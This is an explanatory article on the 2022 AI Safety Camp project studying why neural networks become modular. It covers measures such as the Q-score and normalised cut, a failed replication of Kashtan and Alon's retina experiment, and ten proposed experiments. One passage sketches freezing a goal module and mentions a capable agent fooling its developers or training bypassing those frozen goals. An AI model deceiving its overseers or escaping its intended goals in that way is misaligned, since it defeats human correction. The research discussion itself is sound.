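# The AI Safety Camp modularity project and its ten proposed experiments

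## The project, its question and the call for help

The AI Safety Camp modularity project was a small research effort, begun in early 2022, to explain why some systems divide into distinct parts and others do not. Lucius Bushnaq, Callum McDougall and Avery Griffin did the work, mentored by John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Between April and August 2022 the three published five posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites where much alignment research first appears. The third post listed ten experiments that they hoped other people would run.

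A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple connected units. Its parameters are its adjustable numbers, mostly the strengths of the connections. The loss measures how wrong the network's outputs are, and training is the search for parameters that make the loss small. One search method, gradient descent, is behind nearly all modern AI. It repeatedly makes whichever small change to the parameters would lower the loss fastest. Another method, the genetic algorithm, imitates natural selection by keeping a population of networks, discarding the worst, and copying the best with random alterations.

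A module is a group of a network's parts that interact more with each other than with the rest, and modularity is the degree to which a system divides into such groups. LessWrong's reference page *Modularity* covers the term in both graph theory, where a module is a cluster with more internal links than expected by chance, and biology, where modules appear at every scale from protein structure to organ systems. It is much less clear how to measure the modularity of a neural network, and the team never found a measure it was satisfied with.

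### Hearts, livers and tangles

The starting puzzle came from Wentworth, who had posted about the evolution of modularity in November 2019. Animals have organs such as the heart and liver, with most interactions happening inside each organ and comparatively little between them. Brains have regions that seem to do different jobs. Evolution is a blind process, yet its products often look engineered. When researchers evolve neural networks with genetic algorithms, the networks solve their tasks well, but every part connects to every other part and none has a job of its own.

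This is odd because genetic algorithms deliberately copy evolution. If selection and mutation were enough to produce organs, the copies should produce something organ-like too. Either the copies leave out an important ingredient, or they are too small and simple for the effect to show. The second possibility deserves some weight, since the networks in the classic experiments had fewer than twenty units.

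Some modern networks trained by gradient descent apparently do have modular structure, even though nobody selected for it. That would make gradient descent similar to evolution in this respect, and genetic algorithms the exception. The team had several guesses about why. The layout of modern networks might act like a penalty on connections. Training on a different random batch of examples at each step might resemble a constantly changing environment. Or a network with enough parameters might be impossible to tune as one interconnected whole, so that training succeeds only when the network splits into modules. All of these guesses assume that the modularity is real, but it may not be. Daniel Filan, one of the researchers who reported it, later used a different measure and found no more modularity than would be expected by chance.

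According to LessWrong, there is no universally accepted explanation for modularity in biology. The most prominent candidate is modularly varying goals, which Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed in 2005. An animal's surroundings change in some respects and not in others. If the temperature drops while the terrain stays the same, an animal with separate systems for keeping warm and for moving about can adapt one without disturbing the other. The team began with this idea and tried to reproduce the best-known experiment behind it, but mostly failed.

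### What a selection theorem would be

Wentworth's wider programme gave the project its theoretical frame. A selection theorem is a result about which internal structures a process such as evolution or training tends to produce, and under what conditions. In *Selection Theorems*, the essay that set out the programme, Wentworth starts with agents, meaning systems that pursue goals, and asks what kind of thing a goal is and what kind of data could represent one. Theorists commonly answer with a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each possible outcome. Wentworth doubts that this is quite right, and notes that people who agree on utility functions still disagree about what the outcomes are. In the coherence theorems, which derive utilities from the requirement that an agent's choices not undercut one another, the numbers attach to the outcomes of bets. AI researchers often attach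 them to states of the world, or to whole histories of states. Human goals seem instead to concern the hidden quantities in a person's own picture of the world.

A selection theorist tries to answer such questions by working out what a system must contain, given the selection pressure that shaped it. Modularity is a sensible place to try this because many biological systems are modular, while some systems produced by genetic algorithms are not, and something in the selection process ought to explain the difference. The team wanted a result that would state exactly when modules arise in any kind of system.

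By April 2022 the project had a definition of what it means for a task to change in a modular way, and an informal argument for why such changes might favour modular networks. The three researchers hoped their scattered experiments and ideas would eventually condense into a few theorems, and said openly that they were still exploring.

### Why modules might matter for alignment

One motive was to make trained networks easier to understand. Someone explaining how to tell a cat from a dog will mention the whiskers, the mouth and the shape of the face. If a network had a separate module for each of these, a person could examine them one at a time, which would be far easier than making sense of all the parameters together. Modularity alone wouldn't guarantee this, because a network could split cleanly into modules whose functions people have no words for. The team listed this as an open question.

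The team was optimistic because of the natural abstraction hypothesis, also associated with Wentworth. According to this hypothesis, a short summary of one part of the world can capture most of the information about it that is relevant to other parts, and very different minds will end up using the same summaries. Temperature, for example, is a single number that summarizes the motions of an enormous number of molecules. If the hypothesis holds, the parts of an environment that change separately are also the parts people think of as separate, so modules shaped by those changes should make sense to people. The argument is attractive, but it rests one conjecture on another. The team saw its project as a possible future test of the hypothesis.

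The more ambitious motive concerned goals. People seem able to keep what they want at least partly separate from what they believe and how they plan to get it. If an artificial agent did the same, its goals might sit in their own module, which researchers could find, inspect and perhaps alter. The team sketched how developers could use this to give a superhuman system the values of its harmless predecessor. They would first train an agent while it was still too weak to do harm or fool them, correcting its goals by trial and error. They would then locate the module that held those goals and freeze its parameters. Finally, they would train the rest of the agent to well beyond human ability, in such a way that it always did better by using the frozen module than by growing new goals elsewhere.

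The three wrote that they "highly doubt" this could work. They thought researchers understood agents and selection far too poorly to be drafting alignment strategies, and offered the story only to show why foundational work might pay off. Their doubt seems right, and the final stage looks weakest. Freezing a set of parameters fixes their values but doesn't force the rest of the network to keep using them, and a long training run offers many chances to bypass a part that gets in the way. Modularity would help with finding the goals, but keeping them in control of the network is a separate problem.

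In a modest experimental version, an agent would learn to move around a small two-dimensional world while its objective kept changing. Its navigation skills would stay useful and only the objective would need replacing, so it might develop a slot for the current objective. The team called the idea vague and many months away.

### The team and its money

AI Safety Camp lets newcomers try alignment research under a mentor. *Applications for AI Safety Camp 2022 Now Open!* advertised a virtual camp from January to May 2022, with about an hour of work on a normal weekday and seven hours on weekend sprint days. The mentors included Wentworth, Beth Barnes, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Kokotajlo. Bushnaq, McDougall and Griffin formed the modularity subteam of a larger camp team called Constraints from Selection, and all five posts carry only their three names.

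The first two posts, one introducing the project and the other reviewing biologists' explanations for modularity, went up on 4 April 2022. They came out of about ten weeks of part-time work by people who had never done alignment research before. At the advertised pace, each person would have worked about fifty hours plus the sprint days, which matters when judging the failed replication. The list of ten experiments followed on 16 June, an essay on how to measure modularity on 1 July, and a mathematical post about the flatness of trained networks on 27 August.

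By June the camp was over and the project had become a funded one. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *April 2023*, a payout report from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work meant to benefit the long-term future, list three grants for modularity research:

| Decision date | Recipients | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Bushnaq, McDougall and Griffin | Investigating the origins of modularity in neural networks | $125,000 |
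| September 2022 | David Hahnemann and Luan Ademi | Six months' work on modularity for two people, plus computation | $26,342 |
| January 2023 | Bushnaq | Six months' work for two people on formalisms for modularity in neural networks | $72,560 |

The three grants total $223,902. The Fund listed each as a single line in a long table, without the evaluator's reasoning it published for some other grants, so we don't know what it thought of the project's chances. The stated aim of Bushnaq's grants changed from finding out where modularity comes from in May 2022 to finding a formalism for it by January 2023, perhaps because the team had discovered how hard modularity was to define. By January 2025 Bushnaq was at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and was one of the many contributors to Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

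In *Selection Theorems*, an index to the team's posts, Callum McDougall (2022) credits the work done after the camp to funding from CEA, presumably the Centre for Effective Altruism. The index shares the first two words of its title with Wentworth's essay, but its full title continues with "Modularity". Bergal and colleagues describe the Long-Term Future Fund as part of EA Funds, a project that the Effective Ventures foundations sponsor. The CEA money could well be the $125,000 grant, but neither McDougall nor the Fund says so.

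### Ten experiments for other people

The team said it was handing work over because only one of its members was coding experiments, and it didn't expect that to change soon. It had several theories and a number of ideas for testing them, but few results. It had won a substantial grant a month earlier, and the three continued to publish their own theory through the summer.

Most of the ten experiments came from plans that the team had announced for itself in April. Those plans included trying larger networks, penalizing long connections, using subtasks that depend on one another, and returning to the half of the 2005 paper that the team had skipped. They also included an experiment about an agent with a slot for its objective, but the team left this out of the ten, although it was the only one aimed directly at goals. The experiments offered to volunteers were groundwork on when modules appear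 and how to detect them.

The ten experiments fall into three groups: measuring, training and flatness. The main measuring experiment (9) would compare the existing measures of modularity on one small trained network, since the team had already seen two of them give conflicting results on whether a network was modular. The training experiments, the largest group, would change the conditions under which a network learns and then check for modules. They would vary the goal at random (1), repeat Kashtan and Alon's work with logic gates (3), penalise connections (4), make one subtask depend on another (5) or add noise (8). Experiments 6 and 7 sit between measuring and training. They would test whether networks with more parameters are more modular, and how modular a network is before training. The last two concern flatness, which is how far a trained network's parameters can move before its loss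 rises noticeably. Experiment 2 would test whether modular solutions are flatter than non-modular ones, and experiment 10 would produce tools to visualise flatness.

The post was for people who wanted to get into empirical safety research. It briefly described each experiment and, for most of them, listed a few questions to pursue. Volunteers could comment under the post or send Bushnaq a private message. For the logic gates, they could write to Kashtan, who still had the original code and was willing to share it and help get it running. The team held back other ideas that needed mathematics it had not yet published.

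The post drew only three comments on LessWrong. One reader proposed drawing the loss as a contour map, and someone replying for the team said it was looking for something more specific. Another reader had run a small version of the first experiment on images of handwritten digits and reported a modest effect, but was dissatisfied at having no good way to measure it. Bushnaq may have received more responses privately.

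Hahnemann and Ademi are the most likely to have responded more seriously. Their grant came three months after the list, and the Fund described their topic, modularity, as "a subproblem of Selection Theorems", which places their work in Wentworth's programme. A web search found no public write-up of their work and nothing connecting their grant to the list. They may have published under a title that doesn't show the connection, shared their results privately, or worked on a different part of the problem.

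## Choosing a measure of modularity

Most of the ten experiments need a score for how modular the resulting network is. In April 2022 the team used the Q-score because it had nothing better. By July it had listed its complaints about the Q-score and proposed a replacement, which it had not yet tried on a neural network.

### The Q-score

The Q-score comes from network theory, where researchers use it to find groups among friends, web pages or chemical reactions. They represent each of these as a graph, meaning a set of nodes with edges between some pairs. An obvious way to find modules is to divide the nodes so that as few edges as possible run between groups. Newman (2006), in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, explains why this fails. Putting every node in one group leaves no edges between groups at all, and if we forbid that, splitting off a single node will often win. A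 good division has fewer edges between groups than chance would produce, or equivalently more edges inside them:

Q = (1/2m) Σᵢⱼ (Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m) δ(cᵢ, cⱼ)

Here m is the number of edges in the graph, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if nodes i and j share an edge and 0 otherwise. The degree kᵢ is the number of edges at node i. The term kᵢkⱼ/2m is roughly how many edges we would expect between i and j if someone cut every edge in half and rejoined the halves at random. The group that contains node i is cᵢ, and δ(cᵢ, cⱼ) is 1 when i and j are in the same group and 0 otherwise, so only pairs inside a group count.

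Two triangles joined by a single edge form a graph with seven edges. If each triangle is a group, each group contains three of those edges. The degrees in each triangle add up to 7, half the total of 14, so we would expect (1/2)² = 1/4 of the edges to fall inside each group by chance. Q is therefore 2 × (3/7 − 1/4), or about 0.36. With g groups of equal size, Q can't exceed 1 − 1/g, which is 0.5 for two groups.

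Q scores one division of a graph, so to score the graph itself, researchers look for the division with the highest Q. Six nodes can be split into two groups in 31 ways, but twenty nodes can be split in 524,287, so checking every division is impractical for large graphs. Newman's faster method takes the leading eigenvector of the matrix whose entries are Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m, and assigns each node to a group by the sign of its entry in that eigenvector. The method exactly recovered the two factions of a karate club from a map of friendships made shortly before the club split over a dispute.

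Searching for the best division has a side effect. Even a random graph has some patches that happen to be denser than the rest, and the search will find them. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity in gene regulatory networks* points out that such patches appear more easily when edges are few. So a raw Q means little without a baseline. In simulated gene networks, *Evolution of Networks for Body Plan Patterning* gives values of about 0.29 for random networks and 0.65 for ones designed by hand to be modular. Biologists who evolve networks usually rescale the score:

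Qₘ = (Q_real − Q_rand) / (Q_max − Q_rand)

A value of 0 means the network is no more modular than chance, and 1 means it is as modular as possible. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2007), in *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, obtained Q_rand by averaging over a hundred random networks with the same degrees as the real one. For Q_max they used the ceiling for equal groups given above, 1 − 1/g, where g is the number of modules they found in the real network. Six labelled nodes can be wired in 54 ways with the same degrees as the two triangles, and the best Q for each wiring averages about 0.18. That makes Qₘ about 0.55 for the two triangles.

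### Why the team distrusted it

A neural network isn't already a graph, as a map of friendships is, so researchers have to choose how to turn it into one. The simplest way is to treat each neuron as a node and the size of each weight as the strength of an edge. In image networks, where a connection may be a small grid of weights, researchers collapse the grid into one number, its matrix norm. Other researchers ignore the weights and link neurons whose activations, the numbers they output, rise and fall together. The team saw no deep justification for any of these choices.

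A large weight also doesn't guarantee any influence. Two strong connections may always cancel each other out. If a neuron never switches on, its outgoing weights do nothing but still count towards Q. Whether it switches on can depend on its bias, a constant that the network adds to the neuron's input, but the conversion to a graph discards the biases. The team called this "a pretty big red flag".

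Q has another problem, which the team didn't raise. Its random baseline assumes that any node could connect to any other, but neurons in a standard layered network connect only to adjacent layers. A deep network can therefore look modular just because it can be divided into blocks of consecutive layers. Comparing the network with copies of itself whose weights are shuffled within each layer would correct for this, unlike comparing it with a freely rewired graph.

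The team wanted a measure that depended on the flow of information instead of the wiring. It should be lowest when all pairs of groups share the same amount of information, and highest when the modules exchange no information. It should also allow for modules inside modules, as organs contain cells.

### The normalised cut

In its April post the team wrote that recent papers reporting modules in modern networks had used Q. Daniel Filan corrected this in a comment. The measure in Filan's papers was the normalised cut, or n-cut:

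n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

For each group Xᵢ, W is the total weight of the connections that leave the group, and vol is the sum of its nodes' degrees. Each term is the share of a group's connections that leave it, so a low total means a modular network. The two triangles score 1/7 + 1/7, or about 0.29. The researcher chooses the number of groups beforehand, unlike with Q. The team's criticism of the papers still applies after the correction, because n-cut also uses only weights and not biases.

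For *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), Filan and colleagues trained networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each on small images of handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and everyday objects (CIFAR-10). They trained some with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. They then pruned 90% of each network's weights, divided its neurons into four groups, and compared its n-cut with those of 320 shuffled copies.

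| Images | Dropout | Networks more modular than all their shuffles | Mean n-cut | Mean n-cut of shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | No | 7 of 10 | 2.00 | 2.04 |
| Digits | Yes | 10 of 10 | 1.84 | 2.04 |
| Clothing | No | 10 of 10 | 1.88 | 1.99 |
| Clothing | Yes | 10 of 10 | 1.73 | 2.01 |
| Objects | No | 1 of 10 | 2.06 | 2.00 |
| Objects | Yes | 9 of 10 | 1.84 | 2.00 |

The effect is fairly consistent but small. With four groups, an n-cut of 2 means that on average half of each group's connections leave it, and the paper describes the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Half of the networks trained on objects without dropout were less modular than all of their shuffles. Dropout had a much larger effect. It increased modularity, although Filan and colleagues thought one might expect it to do the opposite, since it encourages neurons to draw on many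 inputs instead of a few.

Their tests on random noise are more troubling for n-cut. They trained networks on images of random pixels with random labels. Networks that failed to learn the labels were mostly no more modular than their shuffles. When the set was small enough for networks without dropout to memorise, all ten of those networks became more modular than their shuffles, with a mean n-cut of 1.88, the same as for clothing. Random labels have no subtasks for modules to correspond to, so n-cut can't be measuring a division of the problem into sensible parts in those networks.

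Filan reran the analysis with a different measure and found no modularity beyond chance. The team reported this in a single footnote that gives neither the measure nor the networks, so it is hard to know how much weight to give the result. Trained networks are still typically more clusterable than untrained ones, and often more clusterable than networks with the same distribution of weights, according to the abstract of Filan's doctoral thesis, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (2024). Both results could be true if a network's modularity depends on how modularity is defined.

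### Counterfactual mutual information

The team's alternative started from mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one quantity tells us about another:

I(B:C) = Σ P(b,c) log₂[ P(b,c) / (P(b)P(c)) ]

The sum runs over all values b and c that two parts of a network, B and C, can take. If B and C are independent, I is zero. If B and C both record the same fair coin toss, I is one bit.

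Unfortunately, two parts of a network can have high mutual information even if no information passes between them. The team imagined a network that counts the ducks and the shadows in a picture on two completely separate tracks, which is as modular as a network can be. Ducks cast shadows, so pictures with many ducks tend to have many shadows, and the two tracks will have high mutual information.

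Subtracting whatever both parts share with the input doesn't help. Suppose the input A is 345,789, B divides it by three to get 115,263, and C adds B's result to A to get 461,052. Because A determines B, everything B shares with C is also shared with A, so the subtraction leaves zero even though C uses B's result. The same problem arises throughout an ordinary network without added randomness, since the input determines every neuron.

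So the team proposed to interfere with the network. First run it on the training data as usual and record how often B takes each value. Then run it again, but set B to values drawn from that record without regard to the current input, and watch how C responds. This breaks the link between B and A while leaving any connection from B to C in place. The formula becomes:

I(B:C) = Σ P_B(b) P_C(c | do(B=b)) log₂[ P_C(c | do(B=b)) / P_C(c) ]

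The notation do(B=b), from the mathematics of causality, means that someone has forced B to equal b, rather than just observed that it does. The result for ducks and shadows is correctly zero, because forcing the duck track to a different value has no effect on the shadow track.

The team had tried the formula only on a thought experiment with coin tosses. The check below, which is not the team's, uses three tiny networks whose parts are single bits. In all three, A is a fair coin toss and B copies A. C copies B in the first network, copies A directly in the second, and computes the exclusive-or of A and B (1 when they differ, 0 when they match) in the third.

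| Network | Does C depend on B? | Ordinary mutual information | Team's formula | Same formula, conditioned on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct copy (C = B) | Yes | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Common cause (C = A) | No | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or (C = A xor B) | Yes | 0 | 0 or infinite | 1 bit |

The formula gives the right answer for the direct copy and the common cause, so it improves on ordinary mutual information, but it fails on the exclusive-or. Forcing B to 0 makes C equal to A, and forcing B to 1 makes C the opposite of A. Either way C is 1 half the time, so its overall distribution doesn't show that B affects it. The formula's result then depends on P_C(c), which the team didn't fully specify. If P_C(c) comes from the runs with B forced, the result is zero. If it comes from the normal run, where A and B always match and C is never 1, the formula divides by zero and the result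 is infinite.

Conditioning on A solves this. It means holding the input fixed, varying B, measuring how much C changes, and averaging over inputs. With A fixed, flipping B always flips C, which gives the correct value of one bit. Neurons often combine signals so that the effect of one depends on another, as in exclusive-or, so anyone implementing the measure should probably use the conditioned version.

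The team had no proof that its formula was right, and was most uncertain about which values to force on B. It was also unsure how to handle modules that span several layers and send information both ways. A commenter worried about estimating distributions over so many neurons at once. The team replied that it would sort activations into about ten bins and count how often each binned value occurred in the training data. That works for a single neuron, but a module of ten neurons would have ten billion possible states. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so nearly every image could produce its own state, and even a slight influence from B might look like a large transfer of information.

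The formula also measures only the exchange between two given parts. To get a modularity score, the team suggested computing the exchange for every way of cutting the network in two, then dividing the average by the minimum. It acknowledged that this would be computationally infeasible for a real network. It hoped to reduce the computation by sampling cuts, searching with a genetic algorithm, and using a measure that is faster to compute for most of the search. It also had not settled how to weight very small groups, how many modules to look for, or whether modules should consist of neurons or features.

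### Experiment 9: do the measures agree?

Experiment 9 would apply all the measures to a very small trained network. The training task might be the retina task, which involves recognising patterns on both halves of an eight-pixel image. Volunteers would check which measures produced the same modules, draw the results to see which looked right, and try to build networks that scored well without being modular. The team had already got conflicting results from two measures, one based on matrix norms and one based on derivatives, which track how a small change in one neuron affects others.

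No public write-up of this exact comparison seems to exist. The closest work is *Clustering Units in Neural Networks* (Lange et al.), which compares ways of grouping neurons. "Upstream" methods group neurons by their relation to the inputs, and "downstream" methods by their relation to the outputs. Methods of the same kind usually agreed with each other, but upstream and downstream methods agreed little. If that holds generally, some of the disagreement the team saw may not be an error in either measure. Neurons that respond to the same part of an image may contribute to different parts of the output, so a researcher has to decide which kind of module to look for.

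Structural modularity, which concerns how a network is wired, is distinct from functional modularity, which concerns whether its parts do different jobs. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, tested how closely the two are related. They built networks from two modules of 25 neurons each and showed each module a different handwritten digit. The network had to report one of the digits, chosen according to whether the two had the same parity (both odd or both even). The modules could solve this task by each recognising its own digit and sending the other a single bit.

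Béna and Goodman controlled the wiring directly. If p is the fraction of possible connections between the modules that exist, then Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)), which runs from 0 for a fully connected network to almost 0.5. They measured specialisation by training a separate network to read each digit from each module, by disabling a module, and by checking how a module's activity varied when one digit stayed fixed. The three measures broadly agreed with each other, but not with Q. Specialisation stayed weak even above Q = 0.4 and rose sharply only near the maximum. At Q = 0.4, about 69 connections still run in each direction to carry a message that needs one bit.

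An earlier version of the work, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, used modules of 100 neurons and gives more exact thresholds. On two of its three measures, specialisation began to rise only above Q = 0.49, when fewer than 1% of the possible connections between modules remained. On the third, it rose from the start but stayed low until about Q = 0.4. A network with Q = 0.35 could therefore have almost no functional specialisation.

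In the training experiments, someone could therefore raise a network's Q from 0.2 to 0.35 while changing little about how it divides its work. Béna and Goodman imposed their modules from outside, and modules that emerge during training may be more closely linked to function, which limits how far the result applies. They also didn't compare Q with other structural measures. Still, I would not accept a rise in Q alone as evidence of useful modules, and a volunteer could add a test such as disabling a module with little extra work.

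### Experiment 6: are bigger networks more modular?

The team guesses that size itself produces modules, because a large enough network is too hard to tune as one interconnected whole, and Experiment 6 would test this. The older networks that usually turned out non-modular had only 10 to 100 parameters.

*Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Casper, Hod and colleagues, 2022) found that image classifiers up to the scale of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, are often highly clusterable, with clusters that specialise. But this doesn't show that large networks are clusterable because of their size. A member of Filan's group, answering questions online, said that most of its large image networks were no more clusterable than small ones when compared with their own shuffles. The large networks' better raw scores probably came from depth, which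 makes it easy to cut a network between layers. ResNets, whose connections can skip layers, were an exception and beat their shuffles by much more.

Network size can distort even the normalised score Qₘ, which is meant to correct for it. Parter and colleagues used Qₘ on the metabolic networks of 117 bacterial species and found a correlation of 0.63 between modularity and how variable a species' environment was. The correlation fell to 0.24 when they controlled statistically for network size, but stayed at 0.59 when they reduced every network to 60 nodes.

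Béna and Goodman's results go against the team's guess, because their modules specialised more when neurons and connections were scarce. When both modules saw both digits, the number of neurons mattered most, and specialisation appeared once a module was too small to recognise both digits by itself. These networks were tiny, so the opposite might hold at the scale the team had in mind. But the simple version of the hypothesis, that adding parameters is enough, has little support. The team's proposed experiment wouldn't settle the question, because it makes networks deeper and their tasks harder at the same time. A better design would widen the layers, keep the depth and task fixed, and compare each network with shuffled versions of itself.

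### Experiment 7: what does training start from?

A network's weights are random before training, and the team described two extremes for what such a network might be like. With scarce channels, noise wipes out most information before it gets far, so distant parts are nearly independent and the network already looks modular. Training then has to build connections that carry useful signals. With scarce modules, almost everything affects everything else, and training has to build the boundaries between modules. The explanation of modularity would be quite different in each case, since under scarce channels long-range communication needs explaining rather than the separation between parts.

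*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* reports that 200 untrained networks, each divided into four groups, all had n-cuts between 2.3 and 2.45, higher and so less modular than the averages for trained and pruned networks. This seems to suggest that modules are scarce, but pruning accounts for much of the gap. The networks that memorised random labels averaged 2.46 before pruning, no better than untrained ones, and 1.88 afterwards. Shuffled copies of the pruned networks scored about 2.0, so removing connections lowers n-cut substantially even when the remaining weights are randomly placed.

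A random network's score also depends on how it was randomized, as the team suspected when it asked whether the choice of initial weights would affect the score. In *Evolution of Networks for Body Plan Patterning*, mutation alone made gene networks look more modular. Networks that mutated without selection reached a Q of about 0.45, compared with 0.29 for randomly generated ones.

None of these scores measures how far information travels, which is the difference between the two scenarios. A direct test would change the activation of one neuron in an untrained network, hold the input fixed, and record how much the neurons in each later layer respond. Repeating this for several ways of setting the initial weights would require no training or search for modules, so it would probably take the least compute of the ten experiments.

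## Training networks that might become modular

The training experiments are 1, 3, 4, 5 and 8, and most of them derive from Kashtan and Alon's 2005 study of modularly varying goals (MVG).

### The retina experiment

Kashtan and Alon evolved tiny neural networks with a genetic algorithm. Each network took as input an image four pixels wide and two pixels high, called the "retina". Certain patterns in the left half counted as a left object (L), and certain patterns in the right half as a right object (R). Under the goal "L and R", a network had to output yes only if both objects were present. When this goal stayed the same throughout evolution, the resulting networks were not modular.

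Kashtan and Alon then alternated the goal between "L and R" and "L or R" every few rounds of evolution. They reported that this time the networks became highly modular by the Q-score. One module handled the left half, another handled the right half, and a small final part combined their answers. Only the final part had to change when the goal changed.

Switching a network from "and" to "or" can take only a tiny change. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) used the same retina and counted any output of zero or more as a yes. Suppose one neuron outputs 1 for a left object and −1 otherwise, and a second does the same for the right. A final neuron that adds their outputs and subtracts 1 computes "and". If it stops subtracting 1, it computes "or". A single mutation could make that switch in the paper's networks, which had up to 129 adjustable numbers.

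### Why switching goals might produce modules

The team argued that MVG should favor modular networks because fewer of their parameters have to change when the goal switches. In a non-modular network, a new goal might require changes almost everywhere, but in a perfectly modular one only a single module has to change. If that module holds a tenth of the parameters, the search for a new solution has a tenth as many dimensions, and searches usually get much harder as dimensions are added. Modular networks should therefore recover faster after each switch and leave more descendants.

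*An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) turns the idea into a model simple enough to solve with equations. In the model, changing goals that share the same sub-problems quickly produce modular structure, and evolution can be much faster than under a constant goal.

The team found no definition of a modular change in the papers that proposed MVG, so it wrote one. Switching between two goals with loss functions L₁ and L₂ is a modular change if there is a network N₁ that reaches the lowest possible loss on L₁ and a network N₂ that reaches the lowest possible loss on L₂, and the two have identical parameters except inside a single module. The definition requires only that such a pair exists, not that evolution or training would find it.

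A commenter pointed out that almost any two goals would count as a modular change under this definition, however little they had in common. Networks often have far more parameters than they need. If 10% of the parameters are enough for either goal, N₁ and N₂ can differ in that 10% and share the other 90%, which do nothing.

The commenter suggested two ways to fix the definition. The first was to count a change as more modular if it needs fewer parameters, but this would mostly measure how easy the goals are. The second was to discard irrelevant parameters before applying the definition. The team agreed that the first was bad and the second more promising. It thought that measuring the information passing between a module and the output might show which parameters were relevant, but it had no way to measure this yet, so it had not fixed the definition.

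### The replication

The team rebuilt the retina experiment with the same image task, the same pair of goals and a genetic algorithm. It replaced Kashtan and Alon's method of choosing parents with a simpler one, because the exact method didn't seem likely to matter. The networks were not modular under either the fixed goal or the alternating goals. Changing the mutation rate, the population size and the method of choosing parents made no difference. The team said the replication had "mostly failed", since it had not copied every detail and had skipped the half of the paper about logic circuits. It was working on a closer copy when it published the result in April 2022.

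The team had two explanations. One was that its setup couldn't find modular solutions. The other was that alternating between the same two goals selects for something other than modularity. A modular network copes well with many changes, including unfamiliar ones, but a non-modular network may cope even better with one particular change. If that change keeps recurring, evolution may find the non-modular network instead.

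The tuning explanation is hard to apply to the retina task, because a modular network can already switch goals with one mutation and a non-modular network can at best match that. Evolution could still produce non-modular networks more often if there are far more of them, and Clune and colleagues did find perfect solutions to the task at every level of modularity they searched.

Their paper also contains a result that counts against both explanations. When Clune and colleagues alternated between the same two goals, with nothing else to encourage modules, their networks did become modular. The effect was strong when the goals changed quickly and weaker when they changed slowly. A genetic algorithm can therefore find modular solutions to the retina task, and switching repeatedly between the same two goals doesn't always favour tangled networks. The team discussed this paper at some length in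 April but didn't mention that result.

The most likely explanation is then some difference in the team's setup. The interval between switches is a strong candidate, since it mattered to Clune and colleagues and the team didn't name it among the settings it varied. The failure is still informative because, as the team said, an effect general enough to explain modularity throughout biology shouldn't disappear when someone changes how parents are chosen.

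Alternating goals have failed to produce modularity in at least one other model. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* describes simulated gene networks in which a contest between host and parasite kept the target pattern of gene activity alternating. No combination of settings made the networks more modular, and modularity didn't evolve even when only half of the relevant genes took part in the contest. An earlier gene-network model had produced modules from two partly overlapping targets, but it presented both targets at once and differed in other ways too.

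### Experiment 3: the logic gates

The team skipped the half of the 2005 paper that used circuits of logic gates, simple components whose inputs and outputs are ones and zeros. Kashtan and Alon evolved a circuit to compute a logical function, then periodically changed one part of the function and kept the rest. They again reported modules that matched the parts of the function.

Experiment 3 is to repeat this with Kashtan's original code. Running the code unchanged would show whether the published effect is there, and changing one setting at a time would then show how fragile it is. The team couldn't test fragility in their own replication because they never had a working version to start from. No independent repeat seems to be public. Clune and colleagues evolved neural networks on logic tasks, but they kept the goal fixed and penalised connections, so their success doesn't test Kashtan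 and Alon's claim about the circuits.

### Experiment 1: goals that never repeat

If repeatedly switching between the same goals does favour non-modular networks tuned to that one change, the remedy is to use randomly sampled MVG (RMVG). In RMVG, the goal changes to a new random combination of the same subtasks each time, so a network can't become tuned to any particular switch. The retina task has too few possible goals for this, since only ten logical functions of L and R depend on both.

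The team proposed a task with handwritten digits instead. A network is given two digits, x and y, and must output ax + by, where a and b are numbers that change every so often. It isn't given a and b, so it can only learn them from its errors. The modular solution would be to recognise each digit separately and combine them at the end.

The LessWrong reader who tried this placed pairs of MNIST digits side by side and trained networks whose second-to-last layer had two neurons. Some networks were always trained to predict x + y. The others were trained to predict ax + by, where a and b were random nonzero integers from −8 to 8 that changed every 10 epochs (passes through the training data). For the last 10 of the 100 epochs, the reader set a and b to 1 so that all the networks finished on the same task. Each network in the second group was therefore trained on nine random goals out of a possible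 256, and most runs would have had no repeats.

To estimate modularity, the reader kept one digit fixed, replaced the other with a random one, and recorded how much the network's activations moved:

change = |v − w| / √(|v| |w|)

Here v and w are the lists of activations before and after the replacement, |v| is the length of v as a vector, and |v − w| is the distance between v and w. In a modular network, the activations of the neurons that process the fixed digit should not change, so a lower score should mean more modularity.

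| Training | Change in activations | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Always x + y | 0.68 ± 0.02 | 4 |
| ax + by, with a and b changing | 0.55 ± 0.05 | About 4 |

The drop of about 19% is more than twice the larger of the two spreads, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The average excludes one or two runs in which a network trained on changing goals failed to predict anything.

The reader was right to distrust the measure, as a small calculation (not the reader's) shows. Suppose a layer has two neurons, one holding a signal p from the first digit and the other a signal q from the second. If q stays at 1 while p goes from 1 to −1, the score is 2/√2, or about 1.41. Now suppose the neurons hold (p + q)/√2 and (p − q)/√2 instead. Both neurons respond to both digits, so the layer is no longer modular. The score is still 1.41, because the second layer is a rotated version of the first, and rotation doesn't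 change distances or lengths.

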